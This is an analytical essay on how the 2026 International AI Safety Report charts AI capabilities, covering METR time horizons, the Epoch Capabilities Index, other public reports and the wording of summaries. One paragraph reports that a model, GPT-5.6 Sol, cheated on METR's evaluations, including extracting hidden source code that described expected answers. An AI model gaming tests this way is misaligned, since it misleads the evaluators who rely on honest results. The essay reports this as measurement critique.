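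| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's measured task length rose from just over two hours to more than three and a half, although the model had not changed. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. Over the full period it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

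METR notes that most of the new values lie within the old margins of error. It considers the revised task set an improvement, but with a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. Adding new values to an old chart therefore overstates progress. GPT-5's revised value of 214 minutes is 2.3 times o3's original 94, but the factor is 1.5 if both values come from the original tasks and 1.8 if both come from the revised ones.

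In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The table above and the 89-day doubling time both predate the correction. At that rate, the horizon doubles nearly eight times from the start of 2024 to November 2025. Taking 20% off the final value removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days. The mistake therefore affects individual models' horizons much more than the overall trend.

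### Projecting from half an hour

Bengio and colleagues project that, if the seven-month trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on 1 December 2025 and compares this trend with two faster doubling times, four months (close to the rate in the October 2025 update) and 89 days. METR calculated the 89-day figure for the 50% horizon, so using it here assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate.

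| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 1 January 2027 | 1.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 January 2028 | 5.9 hours | 38 hours | 190 hours |
| 1 January 2030 | 64 hours | 2,400 hours | 56,000 hours |

The report's arithmetic is sound. If task length doubles every seven months, it reaches about six hours at the end of 2027 and 64 hours, or eight working days, at the start of 2030. But the result depends heavily on the doubling rate, and projections for 2030 range from eight working days to about 28 working years. No test could check the upper figure, because nobody could time a person on a task that long.

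One result can already be compared with the early part of the table. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The seven-month trend does not reach that length until June 2027. The result is also above both of the faster projections for May 2026.

Some of this gap comes from the change in tasks. If the revision had raised the starting value of 30 minutes by 55%, as it did GPT-5's 50% horizon, the 89-day trend would have given about 2 hours 40 minutes in May. Measurement error could explain the remaining difference from 3 hours 6 minutes. The seven-month trend would still have given only about 1 hour 20 minutes. The result is good evidence against using the seven-month rate for the near future, but one model's result isn't enough to determine whether four months or 89 days is the better estimate.

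Errors in the level of the horizon affect such forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate from o1 to estimate when AI could complete tasks that take a person a month. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The task topics are also public, so a developer could train on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to. METR's January revision partly addresses the small number of tasks, but it does not remove the risk that developers train on similar ones. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours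 or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Another weakness is that METR had human times for only five of the 31 additional long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Such estimates can change the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, for which annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer familiar with the code. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found on their own tasks. When they had people unfamiliar with the code attempt four of the problems rated under 15 minutes, the average time was 33 minutes, compared with the roughly four minutes the method had assumed. Underestimating the times for easy problems made weaker models look worse than they were, so the later improvement looked faster.

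The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. Data from Kwa and colleagues support part of this criticism. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix real issues from one of METR's software projects. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. On that evidence, a two-hour horizon might correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR accepts the point and describes its times as those of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

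Its defence is that a constant factor moves the whole line up or down and leaves the doubling time unchanged. This is correct if the factor is the same for short and long tasks, but the SWE-bench Verified experiment shows it may not be. Counting only successful attempts introduces another bias that varies with task length, because people often fail at the longest tasks and the ones who succeed tend to be fast. Kwa and colleagues think this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which would make the measured growth slower than the true growth.

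An hour of human time may also represent different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than METR's method did.

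In Figure 1.7, the growth from under 10 minutes to half an hour lies within the flat range, where a small improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. The next tripling, to 90 minutes, would represent a larger improvement even though it covers the same distance on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian similarly say that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

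However, their results do not overturn the trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the points were almost identical to METR's original estimates. The trend line seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, but the labels in minutes and hours are less reliable, at least for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, few penalize a single mistake, and none require an agent to interact with people or other agents. To find out whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. At a given task length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates on messier and tidier tasks improved at a similar pace. On tasks under an hour, for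 example, both rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

This reply is reasonable for moderately messy work but weaker for the most open-ended work, because no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness and the average was 3.2. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Data from inside AI companies offer a different test. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published in November 2026. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

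These figures allow a rough estimate of time horizons on real work. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups and drawing a logistic curve through them gives:

| Threshold | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon would have doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the two groups. Still, they are consistent with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam also argues that the need for automatic scoring leads benchmark designers to favour tidy tasks.

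Naam's case about the length of the horizon is strong. An 80% horizon of roughly a quarter of an hour on OpenAI's work is far below METR's 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and differences between the models are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. His case about the horizon's growth is less certain. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder work, the success rate would understate progress. The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work, since agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training but only 25% when writing code to run models for users.

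METR's tasks also cover little outside computing. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding in which the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed, so a horizon in hours has little meaning there. Figure 1.7 specifies software engineering tasks, and quoting it without that limit would be misleading.

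### The 16-hour limit and newer results

The available tasks limit how long a horizon METR can measure. To locate the point of 50% success, researchers need some tasks that the agent mostly completes and others that it mostly fails. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and it has few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised set as "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

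Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, well inside the range METR can measure reliably. If its 50% horizon is four to six times as long, it lies between about 12 and 19 hours, around the point where METR stops trusting its measurements. Bengio and colleagues therefore have a practical reason to keep the 80% threshold in the next edition, though 80% horizons will reach the same limit later.

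Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The horizon is longer when such runs count as successes than when they count as failures, so a chart should indicate which rule the evaluators used.

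By September 2026, METR was also using other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Evaluators can learn a good deal from five tasks about what a model does on difficult work, but five are too few to fit a curve like the one behind Figure 1.7.

METR's newest update appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds much longer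 and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

The news summary gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the 2025 paper reported about seven. The same confusion could easily arise in the next edition of the International AI Safety Report, which will have to combine old and new tasks. The report could avoid it by plotting the 50% and 80% horizons from one version of METR's tasks, stating which years of data each doubling time is based on, and labeling any value beyond the measuring limit "at least 16 hours" and excluding it from the trend fit.

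## Deciding whether to combine benchmarks in one index

A *composite index* gives each AI model one number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. A chart of an index can therefore show a single line that continues after individual benchmarks saturate. The 2026 edition's capability chapter has no such line, but a later chapter uses an index for a different purpose.

### The 2026 edition's position

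In their section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that AI is difficult to assess with a single metric because its performance is uneven. It is not obvious what overall score to give a system that solves graduate-level physics problems but miscounts the objects in a picture. They add that nobody maintains a comprehensive, continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities. Researchers also have not agreed on a taxonomy of capabilities.

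They cite two existing reviews, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, and call both, along with their own report, static snapshots. That description fits the AI Index and their report, which are published yearly, better than it fits the hub, because Epoch AI keeps adding results to it.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which the 2026 edition cites in its scenarios for 2030, could serve as the missing taxonomy. One scenario describes systems that have deep knowledge and reason well but still cannot robustly learn new skills, and that manage physical tasks only in controlled places such as factories. A profile like this shows uneven abilities that a single number would hide, but it is hard to chart as a trend.

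The International AI Safety Report uses a combined index to compare two groups of models, but not to show how fast AI as a whole is improving. Figure 3.10 plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks, for the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models' lag is about one year in the caption but less than a year in the text.

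### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method. Anson Ho was in the 2026 edition's writing group, so the group included an expert on the index. The paper came out in December 2025, just after the edition's data cut-off, but the index was already online.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. It uses the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, with a slope added. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *a*, the expected score is

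*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope of score against capability is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. This works even though most models have not been tested on every benchmark.

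Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, one easier than the other. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model X is old and has a score only on the easier benchmark, while model Y and the new model, Z, have scores on both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability *C* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested | 0 | 117 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 | 130 |
| Z | 99.3% | 73% | 5 | 150 |

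If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, X's score of 50% means its capability is also 0. Y's score of 88% has log-odds of about 2, so its capability is 2. Y scores 12% on the hard test, which has log-odds of about −2, so the hard test's difficulty must be 4. Z's score of 73% on the hard test has log-odds of about 1, so its capability is 5.

Model Y is what joins the two tests. Because it took both at a stage when neither was too easy or too hard for it, its results fix the distance between them. X and Z then have places on the same scale, although X never took the hard test. (The formula predicts that X would have scored about 2%.)

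The last column converts capabilities to a more convenient scale. Like the Celsius scale, the ECI has two fixed points. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic studies trail the frontier, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Y were set at 130 and Z at 150 in the example, one unit of capability would equal 6.7 index points and X would be at 117.

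On the easy test, scores rise by 38 percentage points from model X to model Y but by only 11 from Y to Z, so progress appears to slow. The index rises by 13 points and then by 20, which means that progress would in fact have sped up if the models came out a year apart.

The easy test also has almost no influence on how accurately the index places Z. If each test had 500 questions and Z's estimate were based on one test alone, four more wrong answers would lower it by almost 6 index points on the easy test and by 0.3 on the hard test. A saturated benchmark can stay in the index for older models without much harm to the estimates for new ones, as long as the new models have also taken harder tests.

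Very hard benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think that the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. Most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Their estimated difficulties have wide error bars until better models arrive.

Faulty questions can distort the top of the scale. A plain logistic curve rises toward 100%, but the highest attainable score on SWE-bench Verified may be about 84%. With a slope of 1, even a perfect solver's score on SWE-bench Verified would place it only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, or 11 index points in the example. Someone therefore still needs to audit the benchmarks that go into an index.

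### The index from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI gives values for frontier models in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and on its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. The table combines these values with the anchor value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming the anchor is the first version of that model. The last column gives the rise since the previous row as a yearly rate.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since previous row |
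|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Rates over short intervals are rough. If o1's value were 2 points too high, the rate before it would be 21 points a year instead of 25, and the rate after it 15 instead of 12. But an error of that size is too small to explain the jump to o1.

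Epoch AI fitted the trend to many more models. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace had lasted, with no clear sign of another acceleration.

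The timing suggests that reasoning systems account for much of the change, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Some of the gain also comes from larger compute budgets. *Frontier Lag* explains that the ECI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A model with several effort levels therefore enters the index at its highest-scoring and often most expensive level. As with frontier lines, taking the highest score also rewards luck, so it favours models that evaluators have tested in more settings.

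### What an index gains

The main advantage of an index is that it can show a continuous trend across editions. Most of the benchmarks in the interim report's chart had been dropped by the 2026 edition, so few trend lines continue through the series. With an index, the writers could replace a benchmark without starting a new trend line, provided that enough models had been tested on both the old benchmark and its successor.

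An index can also show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Like log-odds, it corrects for the flattening of a single benchmark's scores near the bottom and top of the scale, to the extent that the logistic function fits the data.

Epoch AI's 90% figure would be the same with other anchors. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, every yearly rate would be five times as large, and the ratio between the rates would not change. But the finding depends on whether equal steps on the scale represent equal progress. No experiment can settle that, because nobody has an independent measure of general capability to compare the scale with.

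A lag between two groups is safer. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 145 today and closed models reached 145 a year ago. Stretching or compressing the scale would not change the one-year lag, because the lag depends only on the order of the models and their dates. The lag shown in Figure 3.10 is therefore one of the most reliable uses of the index, and because it is expressed in months, readers can understand it without knowing what an index point is.

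Some evidence suggests that conclusions hold when the index changes. *Frontier Lag* repeats its analysis with the rival index from Artificial Analysis, which covered 55% of the study's 18,574 papers, and two of its main results keep the same direction. This is a weak test because the results could still have changed in size, and the two indices may share some benchmarks and therefore some of the same faults.

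### What an index loses

An index point has no everyday meaning. A score of 25% on FrontierMath means a model solved a quarter of the problems, and a time horizon of 30 minutes corresponds to half an hour of a person's work, but an ECI of 150 is only the position assigned to GPT-5 on a scale. Ratios between ECI scores are not meaningful either. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is 33% higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but that doesn't make the newer model 33% more capable. Subtracting 100 from every score would preserve all the comparisons between models but change the 33% to 160%.

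Averaging is a more serious problem in a report on safety. Suppose one system scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in coding, and another scores the reverse. If the two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and weight, both systems get the same index, which predicts about 75% on each test. That is 15 points too low for each system's better subject and 25 points too high for its worse one. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know which system writes better code, and the index doesn't show that.

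The selection of benchmarks affects the average too. *Frontier Lag* groups the ECI's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these groups is specific to laboratory biology or persuasion, which both matter for risks the Safety Report covers. If systems gained 10 points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere, a simple average would rise by 2.5 points with a quarter of the benchmarks in mathematics and by 5 points with half. The ECI weights benchmarks in a more complicated way, but it can't include tests that nobody has built. Benchmarks tend to test tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train on, so the measured acceleration may be larger than the acceleration in work that is hard to check.

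New scores can also change old values, because benchmark difficulty and model capability are estimated together. A new score can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and then the estimated capability of every model that took it. Epoch AI has given o1 a value of 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in another. That difference is tiny compared with the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so revision is a weak reason to reject the index, though it is still better to take all the values in a chart from one edition. GPT-5 will stay at exactly 150 in every edition because the scale is anchored to it, which does not mean its ability is known with certainty.

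The objection about averaging seems the strongest of these. It rules out using an index as the only chart in a capability chapter, but the chapter could still show an index beside separate benchmark scores.

### How three other public reports handled the choice

Three other groups had to decide how to present many test results to policymakers in public reports. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the closest comparison, because Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The other two reports are Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

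| Report | How it presents capability | What it shows that the Safety Report does not | What the Safety Report shows that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Many separate benchmarks, 11 of them rescaled to a human baseline | Rankings of companies and countries; tests of legal and financial work | A chart of task length; scenarios for 2030 |
| AISI | Its own tests, grouped by risk area | Measured expert baselines and error bars for skills relevant to misuse | Named systems on public benchmarks |
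| United Nations | Three separate benchmarks in its opening chart | Results up to spring 2026, including Humanity's Last Exam | Coding scores; the success rate behind its task lengths |

Stanford HAI's chart comes closest to an index for AI in general, and its unit is easier to understand than the ECI's. It shows the best model's result each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above the baseline. The chart runs from 2012 to 2025 and puts image recognition, reading, mathematics and computer use on one axis.

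Scores above 100% on the common axis can mislead. With the baselines given earlier, about 70% for GPQA Diamond and 90% for MMLU, a perfect score would be 143% on the first and 111% on the second. One benchmark's line might therefore be higher only because the people who set its baseline scored lower. Readers could also mistake rescaled scores for raw ones. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a single year, which could suggest that AI solved nearly every problem, but the same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025.

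Stanford HAI also warns of faulty benchmarks more prominently than the Safety Report does, with a chart of nine tests. The highest figure in the chart is 42%, for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The text describes this as the share of invalid questions, but the axis label is "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. If it means that here, the 42% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

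For most of its results, AISI uses questions it wrote itself instead of public benchmarks. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks and repeats each task ten times per model unless otherwise noted in a caption. Its biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models do up to 60% better, which is a score of about 61% (38% × 1.6). In another AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet.

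A policymaker concerned about biological misuse learns more from those results than from a GPQA score or an index, but outsiders can't check the questions. AISI also states that it aims to show broad trends, not to compare specific models or developers, so its charts are little help to someone deciding about a particular system.

The UN panel's opening chart resembles Figure 1.4 and also uses Epoch AI's data. It shows GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which had disappeared from the Safety Report's charts. It specifies that FrontierMath means Tiers 1 to 3 and labels its axis "Best published score". Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, which shows that scores kept rising rapidly after August 2025.

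The panel gives a FrontierMath score of 19% for January 2025, while Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 10% at the start of that year. The difference could be because a best published score may include results that Epoch AI did not produce itself. The panel's later values are 88% for FrontierMath and about 95% for GPQA Diamond, so two of the three lines in its chart are approaching the top. An index would help most in this situation. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel will probably need new benchmarks by then.

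The four reports are hardest to reconcile on the gap between open-weight and closed models. The Safety Report estimates it at about a year, using the ECI. AISI estimates four to eight months, based on external data. Stanford HAI uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and reports that the best closed model leads by 49 points, or 3.4%.

Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so a lead of 49 points means that voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time. The 3.4% figure doesn't correspond to a win rate, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 2% without changing how often either model wins. The Safety Report's lag in months is much easier to use, although the disagreement with AISI shows that the lag depends on the choice of tests.

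### Using an index in the next edition

It would be best to print the ECI beside the benchmark chart. The index would show whether progress had sped up since the report's previous edition, and the separate scores would show in which areas. The caption should name the edition of the index, list the groups of benchmarks in it, and name the two anchor models to give readers a familiar comparison. It should report changes in points per year or lags in months, never as percentages of an index score.

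The writers could also use the index to show where a model's abilities are uneven. The fitted formula predicts each leading model's score on every benchmark. A small table could list the benchmarks on which a model scored much higher or lower than predicted, as in the example where it scored 90% and 50% but the index predicted 75%. Policymakers could then see which abilities the index misrepresents, and evaluators would have a reason to test those abilities separately.

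## Wording the findings and dating them

Many people will know the capability charts only from a sentence in a summary, a press release or a news article. Chapter 1 of the 2026 edition contains the charts and their discussion, after a one-page list of key developments, a three-page Executive Summary and an introduction. The Chair's office also issued a press release on publication day. The table follows three findings through these texts. The wording is from Bengio and colleagues, except in the last row, where it is from *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026).

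| Text | Length of software tasks | Science questions | Mathematical Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | 30 minutes, "around 80% of the time" | "leading models now exceed PhD-level experts" on GPQA Diamond | Five of six problems "under competition-like conditions" |
| Introduction | Not mentioned | "as well as subject-matter experts" | Not mentioned |
| Key developments | About half an hour, "reliably" | No comparison with experts | "gold-medal performance" |
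| Executive Summary | Not mentioned | "expert-level questions", with no comparison | Not mentioned |
| Press release | "multiple hours", with no success rate | "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks" | "gold-medal performance" |

The key developments, the Executive Summary and the press release all keep the word "jagged", so even someone who reads only one of them learns that performance is uneven. They leave out most details of how the tests worked.

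### From "80% of the time" to "reliably"

In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues attribute the 80% result to one study and limit it to "well-specified" software engineering tasks. In the key developments, they write that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. They leave out the study, the success rate and the word "well-specified", as well as the warning in section 1.3 that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings and that a production-ready success rate may require innovations.

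"Reliably" seems too strong a word for an 80% success rate. An agent with that rate fails one task in five. If a job consists of five such tasks and the failures are independent, the agent gets all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

The sentence combines a claim about selected tasks with a number about typical ones. Its best defence is the word "some", because agents are reliable on some tasks in the ordinary sense. GPT-5, for example, never failed on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. But half an hour is then the wrong number, because it is the length at which the success rate across different tasks is 80%. "About four times in five" would have been clearer than "reliably".

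In the press release, the Chair's office gives a different task length, writing that systems became able to complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The nearest match in the report is the 50% result in section 1.2, for tasks of just over two hours. A journalist who read both texts on 3 February would have found half an hour in one and multiple hours in the other, and neither passage gives the success rates that explain most of the difference.

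The task length means very little without a success rate. The logistic curve for GPT-5 still predicts 26% success on eight-hour tasks, so "some tasks that would take a whole working day" would have been about as defensible as "multiple hours". PR Newswire (2026) carried the first version of the release under the same title. The updated version of 5 February added a link and a quotation from an Indian minister but kept the capability wording.

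The key information for section 1.3 also omits the threshold. It includes the projection of multi-day tasks by 2030 and the condition that the current rate of improvement continues, but only the body of the section specifies that the projection is for 80% success.

### Which experts, and on which questions

Section 1.3 cites a source for the claim that models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, but it gives no scores and does not describe the experts. "Exceed" is a fair description, since leading models score about 85% and the January 2025 edition gives an expert baseline of 70%. The introduction to the 2026 edition is more cautious, saying only that models answer PhD-level questions "as well as" experts.

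The press release's phrase "PhD-level expert performance" is easy to misread in two ways. The 70% is what specialists scored on questions in their own fields. A single physicist who took the whole test, including chemistry and biology, would probably score much lower, so the comparison understates how broad the models' knowledge is. Readers may also infer that models can do the work of a scientist with a PhD, which a multiple-choice test can't show. Bengio and colleagues distinguish test performance from research performance in section 1.3, where they write that models could reach research-level performance in the next few years. The press release doesn't make this distinction.

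The press release still has the word "benchmarks", so an attentive reader can tell that the comparison is about tests. But it drops "some", which stood before "scientific benchmarks" in section 1.3, and the name GPQA Diamond, which readers need to look up the result. A version with the essentials would be: "In October 2025, leading models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 70%."

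### What is left of the Olympiad result

Chapter 1 describes the conditions of the Olympiad test twice, as "a structured test setting" in section 1.1 and as "competition-like conditions" in section 1.2. Neither phrase appears in the key developments or the press release. This makes the evidence look weaker than it was, because readers who see only "gold-medal performance" can't rule out that the systems had unlimited time or access to published solutions. Even in chapter 1, Bengio and colleagues do not explain which competition rules applied.

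Another omission makes AI look more capable. The key developments and the press release use the result to support a statement that *general-purpose* AI has improved, but they don't mention that the systems were specialised for mathematics. The opening of section 1.2 goes further, claiming that leading systems perform at gold-medal level in "mathematics competitions", although the chapter gives evidence from only one competition.

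The word "questions" in the key developments is well chosen because it limits the claim to the problems and does not imply that an AI system entered the contest and won a medal.

The summaries also leave out a finding in section 1.2 that contrasts with the Olympiad gold medal. According to a table there, most experts agree that general-purpose AI cannot solve mathematics and science problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". Many people would assume that Olympiad problems require both, and Bengio and colleagues don't explain how the two statements fit together.

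### What reaches the Executive Summary

The Executive Summary includes none of the three capability charts, no MMLU or GPQA scores, and no time horizons. Two numbers from the work on task length, "about half an hour" and "under 10 minutes", appear in the key developments on the page before. The Executive Summary has one numerical test result, from the chapter on risks. In a competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The press release has a different cybersecurity result, a place in the top 5% of teams in a major competition. A rank depends on who else took part, so it is less informative about the agent than the share of vulnerabilities it found.

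Leaving out the scores is defensible because the Executive Summary's message, essentially that capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly, will stay true for longer than any score. However, nobody can check such a statement against a test. The Executive Summary also keeps the most important general caution, the "evaluation gap", which is the finding that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The press release's paragraph on capabilities includes no equivalent caution.

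### Nine weeks between cut-off and publication

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, just over nine weeks after its data cut-off at the end of November 2025. Some gap is unavoidable because several groups of reviewers have to read a consolidated draft and the writers then have to address their comments.

The gap matters more the faster the measured quantity changes. A time horizon of 30 minutes at the cut-off would have grown by publication day to about 37 minutes if it doubled every seven months, 43 minutes if it doubled every four, and 50 minutes if it doubled every 89 days. The report was therefore a little behind when it appeared, and its figures are much further behind when quoted later. By 10 September 2026, the horizon would be about 1.3, 2.5 or 4.6 hours at the same three rates.

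The wording makes this ageing hard to notice. "Can now" and "a year ago" in the key developments refer to late 2025 and late 2024, but a reader in September 2026 will naturally count back from September. The press release is clearer because its capability findings begin with "In 2025".

Bengio and colleagues call the report an "up-to-date" scientific assessment in the introduction, and the Chair's office repeats the term in the press release. In the evidence gaps of section 1.2, however, they count it among several reviews that are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Both descriptions were reasonable in February, but only the second would still suit a copy downloaded a year later.

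The January 2025 edition set a precedent for handling late results by including a Chair's note on o3. The 2026 edition has no such note, although a few lines at the front would have been enough to tell readers about METR's revised time horizons, which came out five days before the report.

### Why the Key Updates exist, and what came after them

In the foreword to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) writes that significant changes can occur within months, "sometimes weeks". The updates are meant to cover the most important changes between full editions. In the accompanying article, Bengio and colleagues give reasoning models as an example. In January 2025 these models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October they had become "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily.

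Updates also become outdated. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio calls the update a "snapshot", a term the 2026 edition also uses for itself. Frequent updates reduce how long readers rely on old results, but only if they continue. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio as saying the aim was to "continually provide" timely updates ahead of the 2026 report. This was not a commitment to any update after February 2026.

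The series seems to have had no capability update since then. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts two Key Updates since January 2025, both published that year, on its page *First key update* (2025). The department last changed the page on 1 June 2026, but the count could be older. News coverage from September still treats the February edition as the current one.

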